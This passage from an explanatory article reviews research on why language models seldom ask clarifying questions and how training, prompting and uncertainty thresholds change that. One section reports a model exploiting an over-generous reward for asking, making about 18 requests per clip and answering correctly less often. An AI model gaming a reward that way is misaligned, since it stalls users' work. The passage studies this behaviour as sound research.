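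Early commitment makes guessing more harmful, but it doesn't explain why a model guesses. Under the rule for asking, stating an assumption is a good alternative to a question if the user can easily correct it. But these results suggest that even after a correction, the user may get a worse answer than a complete request would have produced. The 39% may overstate the everyday loss, because real users don't usually reveal one fact at a time. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still became much less reliable when the team split instructions into only two pieces.

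### Instructions not to stop

Some models may not ask clarifying questions because someone instructed them not to. Developers publish guidance on when their models should ask, and companies that build products on those models add instructions that users never see.

The published principles allow models to ask. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec permits both asking and assuming, as its Rochester and Giants examples show. Anthropic leans further towards asking, at least for agents. In a post on building trustworthy agents, it describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforcing its choice to pause rather than assume. Anthropic also quotes Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, as favouring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. But Anthropic warns that an agent that stops at every possible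 question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

Practical advice to developers, however, can discourage questions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for people who build products on that model, lists behaviour they may want to correct, including stopping before the work is done or "asks permission for work you already requested". It refers developers with this problem to a section headed "Finish the whole task". If a manager has asked an agent to do the payroll, asking permission to do it wastes time, but asking how the company pays overtime does not. A developer who tells the agent to finish without stopping may suppress both questions.

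Instructions written for earlier models can also be unnecessary for later ones. According to Anthropic's guide, some earlier models gave so many updates that developers added lines such as "hold all findings for the final response". The guide advises removing such lines because Claude Fable 5.1 already writes fewer updates during long tasks. It also warns that a product may not be receiving the updates, because they are off by default. These updates are progress notes rather than questions, but a user watching a silent agent can't tell whether it had nothing to say, was following an instruction, or wrote something the software didn't show.

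Experiments confirm that instructions affect whether models ask or abstain. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions when the user was described as a busy executive rather than as someone waiting to help. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making them much more likely to abstain on answerable questions. But Baan and colleagues' models rarely asked even when the prompt contained only the question. Obedience can therefore explain why a model asks less in one product than in another, but not why it rarely asks by default.

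### Which causes have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for instructions, because changing only their wording changed how often the same model asked. Reasoning training comes next, supported by the matched comparisons and the last stage of Tülu 3, though newer models vary and most of the evidence concerns abstention in general. Neither instructions nor reasoning training can explain GPT-4o's behaviour, because it wasn't trained to reason at length before replying, and models of its generation seldom asked even without instructions to answer directly.

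Preference training has the third-strongest evidence but is a more likely source of that default. Many reward models are biased against hedges, and preference training coincided with less hedging in two model families. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from less hedging to fewer questions. Some tuned models ask more questions than their untuned versions, so any effect must depend on how the developer trains the model.

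The evidence on demonstrations is weaker. Tülu 3 abstained less on questions with missing context, and Llama 7B asked fewer clarifying questions, but nobody has shown that a lack of demonstrations caused either change. The evidence on test scoring is the weakest, although the arithmetic is the most certain part of the account, because there is no comparison between two copies of the same model, one developed to score well under ordinary marking and the other under marking that penalises errors and gives credit for useful questions.

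## Can models be taught to ask when they should?

The easiest way to make a model ask more questions is to tell it to. When Dutta and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, its wrong assumptions fell by about two thirds, but it often asked about things the user had already settled. Other methods measure how ambiguous a request is before the model replies, use past cases to set a threshold for asking, or train the model on the results of its questions.

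### What prompting alone achieves

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models images that hid the answer to a question, for example an object behind some blocks. The model could name the object, say it didn't know, or ask for help, such as having someone move the blocks. The models were right 79.8% of the time on average with a clear image, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for a better view first.

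A hint that moving the blocks might reveal the object, or a similar hint for other kinds of image, raised accuracy to 25.8%, which is no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking until the test ran out of steps. A worked example in the prompt didn't solve the problem either, because on the block images models tended to repeat the example's answer or keep asking.

Some models asked for help fairly often without any hint, but not because they could tell what would help. When De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing, one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose a request for help 49% of the time, up from 37%. It seems to have been avoiding "I don't know" rather than looking for information.

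### Estimating ambiguity before replying

Prompting a model to ask if the request is ambiguous leaves the judgement to the model. INTENT-SIM, Zhang and Choi's scoring method, has the model simulate users' replies to a clarifying question and measures how much they differ. A smaller model groups the replies by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups. For the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, for a score of 0.72 bits. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk", the replies split 60 to 40 between the back of a car and a large chest, for a score of 0.97 bits. A system that could ask only one question would ask about the trunk because its score is higher.

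Because the simulated replies are about what the user wants, doubt about the facts doesn't raise the score. But the score doesn't measure whether the model could use the reply. A model that has learned how many awards Houston won but nothing about her nominations may get the same score as one that has learned both. The method also depends on the question the model generates, because the simulated users may all agree if that question misses the ambiguity that matters.

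Tang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the *Jungle Book* question, account for the model's knowledge by separating world ambiguity from model ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of different correct answers a question has across its readings. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers a particular model can give. The *Jungle Book* question has a world ambiguity of two, but a model ambiguity of one for a model that knows only the 2016 cast.

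Their method, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity by going from each answer to a clarified question and back:

1. The software has the model list every plausible answer, several times over. Suppose the lists contain Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and, wrongly, Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film.
2. For each name, the model rewrites the question so that this name should be the only right answer. For Holloway, it might write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"
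3. The model answers each rewritten question several times.
4. The software keeps a name if it is the most common answer to its own question and appears often enough to pass a threshold. Murray's question would probably mention the 2016 film, and the model would answer "Johansson", so Murray drops out.
5. The model abstains if no names remain, answers if one does, and otherwise asks.

On 100 carefully checked questions, Tang and colleagues compared the answers CircleClar kept with the answers each model could actually give. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar's F1 was 74, and the best alternative scored 64. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored about 69, which was hardly better than asking the model once for a list (68) and worse than an older method that answers several clarified versions of the question (78). Stronger models put fewer false answers on their lists, so the check has less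 to remove.

In most tests, CircleClar also chose between answering, asking and abstaining better than prompting did, even when the prompt stated the same rule. It measured model ambiguity better overall than four other scores, including INTENT-SIM. Most of those four were close to random guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to INTENT-SIM, which estimates what users might mean, not what the model knows.

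Mistakes can survive the cycle when the model is confident in them. If it is confident that Murray voiced the snake, it will return to his name every time. CircleClar also ignores how likely each reading is, so it would ask about a second film even if only one user in 100 had it in mind. Weighting the surviving answers by how often simulated users want them, as INTENT-SIM does, might help.

Both methods need many model calls before the user sees anything. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) moves that work into training. Several different models answer each query, and strong disagreement between their answers suggests that the query needs clarifying. Another model checks whether the query lacks something important, and a further model resolves any conflict between the two signals. A single model trained on the resulting labels can then decide in one reply whether to ask.

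For medical and legal problems that may need several questions, *INFOGATHERER* (2026) keeps the model's beliefs in separate software, much as the Battleship program did. It links possible conclusions to evidence in reference documents, then asks about whatever should reduce its uncertainty most. If someone with a sore throat and a cough might have an allergy, flu or COVID, it could ask about loss of smell. The software can count vague evidence towards "one of these three" without dividing it between them. The system answers once one conclusion is likely enough, and abstains if it reaches its question limit first.

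### A threshold with a guarantee

Any score for uncertainty needs a cut-off above which the model asks. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, choose the cut-off so that a robot succeeds at a rate its user has set. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes four actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot discards the options below a threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

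The threshold comes from past cases in which the right option is known. One sorts these cases by the probability that the model gave to the right option, from highest to lowest. The threshold is the k-th probability on the list, where

k = (N + 1) × target success rate, rounded up

and N is the number of past cases. Suppose there are nine, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.30. For a target of 90%, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.10. The table shows what the robot would do with three sets of probabilities, if every other option is below 0.10.

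| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Target of 80% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | Use the plastic bowl | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | Use the plastic bowl | Use the plastic bowl |

The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With nine old cases there are ten possible places, and in eight of them the right option reaches the 80% threshold. In those eight, the robot takes the right action if it is the only option left. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to the person, who picks the right one.

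This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. More wrong options will then pass the threshold and the robot will ask more often, but it will still reach its target. With only nine cases, though, the result depends heavily on which nine they are. Ren and colleagues used 400 and adjusted the cut-off to be 99% confident of reaching the target with that particular set.

Tasks with several steps need a further change. If each of five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole task would succeed only 33% of the time. The researchers therefore rank whole tasks by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. In simulations and on real robots, their method needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

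The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the old ones and that the person always chooses correctly. It would no longer hold if a robot calibrated in home kitchens were used in a hospital. The target is also an average that counts every failure equally. A robot could meet an 80% target and still make its mistakes on the metal bowls, so a user who wants to protect the microwave should set a stricter target.

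### Rewarding what happens later

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated raters to test a remedy for the bias that comes from rating one reply at a time. For each user question, they compared a direct answer with six clarifying questions. Simulated users, each wanting a different answer, replied to every clarifying question, and the model then answered each user. The researchers scored the direct answer and each clarifying question by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

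The table applies this to the *Jungle Book* question, with one user for each film.

| First reply | Model knows both casts | Model knows only the 2016 cast |
|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | Satisfies 1 of 2 users | Satisfies 1 of 2 users |
| "Which film do you mean?" | Satisfies 2 of 2 users | Satisfies 1 of 2 users |
| Reply that training favours | The question | The answer, because of the tie |

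The reward therefore follows model ambiguity, because a question scores well only if the model can use the reply. But the burden of asking affects the reward only through the tie rule, so a question that helps one user in ten scores higher than a direct answer, even though it delays the other nine.

Llama 3 8B achieved an F1 of 24.8 when it answered directly. A version trained to choose between answering and asking scored 29.1 and asked 57% of the time, and a version that always asked scored 36.5. The last score may overstate the benefit of asking, because GPT-4 simulated the users and could see the expected answer. Asking raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one meaning. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

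The training did less to teach the model when to ask. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose which questions to clarify, and 23.4 when the same share was chosen at random. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4%.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and make the model pay for the user's time. After each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the software scores the result:

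reward = task score − length penalty + engagement score

The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, and another model judges how engaging the conversation was. The reward for the reply is the average over several simulated continuations.

In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained version first asked about the user's preferences, and its final code passed every test. A judge that saw only the first replies preferred the original model's reply, but the reward that accounted for later turns was much higher for the question.

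Training also did better than a prompt encouraging the same model to ask. The trained model's code passed the tests on 13.0% of a set of programming problems, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model and 9.3% for the original. On hard mathematics problems, the trained model scored 16.5%, the prompted model 12.5% and the original 11.0%.

### Rewarding useful questions

Simulating a whole conversation takes a lot of computation when repairing software takes an agent dozens of steps. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore worked out in advance which questions were likely to help. They removed information from reports of software problems and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing details of the error, such as a crashed program's error message, seemed to matter most, though the ranking is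 uncertain.

They also compared questions users could probably answer with questions they couldn't. A user can share an error message or a version number, but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal parts run.

From these results, they built a reward for an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI, which scores each set of questions on four properties:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + relevant)

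Questions are new if the report doesn't already answer them, specific if they don't just repeat a template, answerable if the complete report contains the answer, and relevant if they ask for the kinds of information that helped the agent most. The software checks the properties in that order, and a set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing, because otherwise the model could score well on "answerable" by asking for facts it already had.

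The table shows how the coding agent did on 250 shortened reports after a simulated user had answered each model's questions.

| Who asked | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and did about as well, with a gap of 1.2 points, or three problems. By asking, it recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. After training only on example conversations, the same model solved 24.2% of the problems. The rest of the improvement came from training with a reward.

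Even so, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, roughly the same share as GPT-5's. The study shows that a small model can learn what to ask about. But every report in the test lacked some information, so there is little evidence on whether the model would refrain from asking when a report was complete.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train an agent on that decision too. Suppose it must choose between two flights that arrive at different times, and could ask whether the user has a deadline for arriving. To measure what that question is worth, the researchers stop a simulated conversation and continue it in two ways several times each, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks about the deadline, and in others it carries on as it would have anyway. Then

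value of asking = average score after asking − average score without being made to ask

If the averages are 0.8 and 0.5, the question has a value of 0.3. The agent may still ask on its own in the second set of runs, so a question it would have asked anyway gets a low value. A small program, the controller, learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from the same runs. The researchers repeat the measurements throughout training because a question can become less valuable as the agent gets better at managing without it. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

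One of the tests checks whether an agent asks when instructions are vague and goes ahead when they are complete. All figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7% |
| Best of four prompting methods | 71.6% |
| Training on task scores alone | 66.1% |
| Training on example conversations | 77.5% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% |

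Training on task scores alone barely changed these decisions, which suggests that the improvement comes from the comparison with not asking. CLEAT's lead over training on examples is less certain, because results from training on examples varied by about five points between runs.

This kind of accuracy doesn't show how often an agent asks. Suppose half of 100 requests are vague. An agent that asks about all 50 vague requests and 16 clear ones makes 84 correct decisions. An agent that asks about 34 vague requests and no clear ones also makes 84, but it interrupts users about half as often. An agent can also decide correctly when to ask and still not get the details it needs. On the same test, CLEAT recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another set of incomplete requests, it settled every missing point in only 34.9% of cases.

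### When asking pays too well

De Min and colleagues show what happens if the reward for asking is too high. They trained two models that accept images, giving 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a fixed reward r for a sensible request for help. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering and r by asking, so it should ask when

p < r

If r is 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The earlier rule for asking gives the same threshold when a question takes away a quarter of the value of a right answer and a wrong guess does no further harm. If r is 1, asking takes nothing away, so no answer can get a higher reward than another question.

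The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-VL-3B on video clips where an earlier or later frame would reveal the answer. The training included no such clips.

| Reward for asking | Right answers | Requests for help per clip |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

With a reward of 0.5 or 0.75, the model learned to ask once or twice and then answer. With a reward of 1, it asked almost endlessly and gave correct answers less often than before training. This last version would have ranked first on a test that counted only how often models asked.

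The other model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, didn't collapse when asking earned a full point. It made 3.7 requests per case, and its average accuracy over all seven kinds of image rose from 4.5% to 40.7%. Training doesn't always find the easiest way to earn a reward, but it would be unwise to rely on that when a slightly lower reward for asking removes the incentive to collapse.

### New tasks, real users and stronger models

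Training can carry over to new tasks, but some improve much more than others. With a reward of 0.75, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 43 points on the video clips, which were new to it. On objects hidden behind blocks, also new to it, its accuracy rose only from 0% to 13.6%, although it got every one right when it could see the object. CLEAT raised Qwen3-4B's score on a travel-planning task from 26.7% to 63.7%, but only from 49.1% to 57.7% on a guessing game it hadn't trained on. After fine-tuning on the cost of consulting an expert, one of You and colleagues' models made worse choices when waiting cost more than it ever had in training.

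A model may also carry the habit of asking over to a new kind of task without the judgement of when to ask. Wu and colleagues trained a version of CollabLLM on programming, then tested it on questions about short texts, some of which were ambiguous. The last column of the table shows the rate of asking on ambiguous questions divided by the rate on clear ones.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Ratio |
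|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16.3% | 9.6% | 1.7 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 1.9 |

Training roughly tripled how often the model asked for clarification, on both ambiguous and clear questions, so it became hardly any more selective. If ten questions in 100 were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about five of them and on about 25 of the clear ones. GPT-4o asked too rarely, but its requests were more often justified.

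Most of these studies relied on simulated users, but Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than the comparison group and finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model. People with the prompted model took the longest, about 6% longer than those with the original (calculated from the published savings), and one complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". Another user said CollabLLM had made them think of things they would never have thought of. CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information the user had already given.

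This is the best evidence that training models to ask can help real people. The questions also saved time overall, which is encouraging. But everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so a model that produced a good draft immediately couldn't have saved them much time. People writing something personal may also welcome questions more than people who want a fact or a bug fix.

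There is less evidence on stronger models. The models trained in the CollabLLM, CLARITI, CLEAT and *ProactiveBench* experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on models of three sizes. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, models trained with CLEAT still answered 2 to 2.5 percentage points more requests correctly than models trained on task scores alone. Larger models might benefit less from such training because they can work out more of the missing information themselves, or they might benefit more because they make better use of replies.

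A developer may not need to retrain the largest model. CLARITI only writes the questions, and in the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues it passed the answers to a separate coding agent with 36 billion parameters. CLARITI could also write questions for a stronger agent, but it learned to ask for the information that helped this one. An agent that can find the cause of a crash by itself would need different questions.
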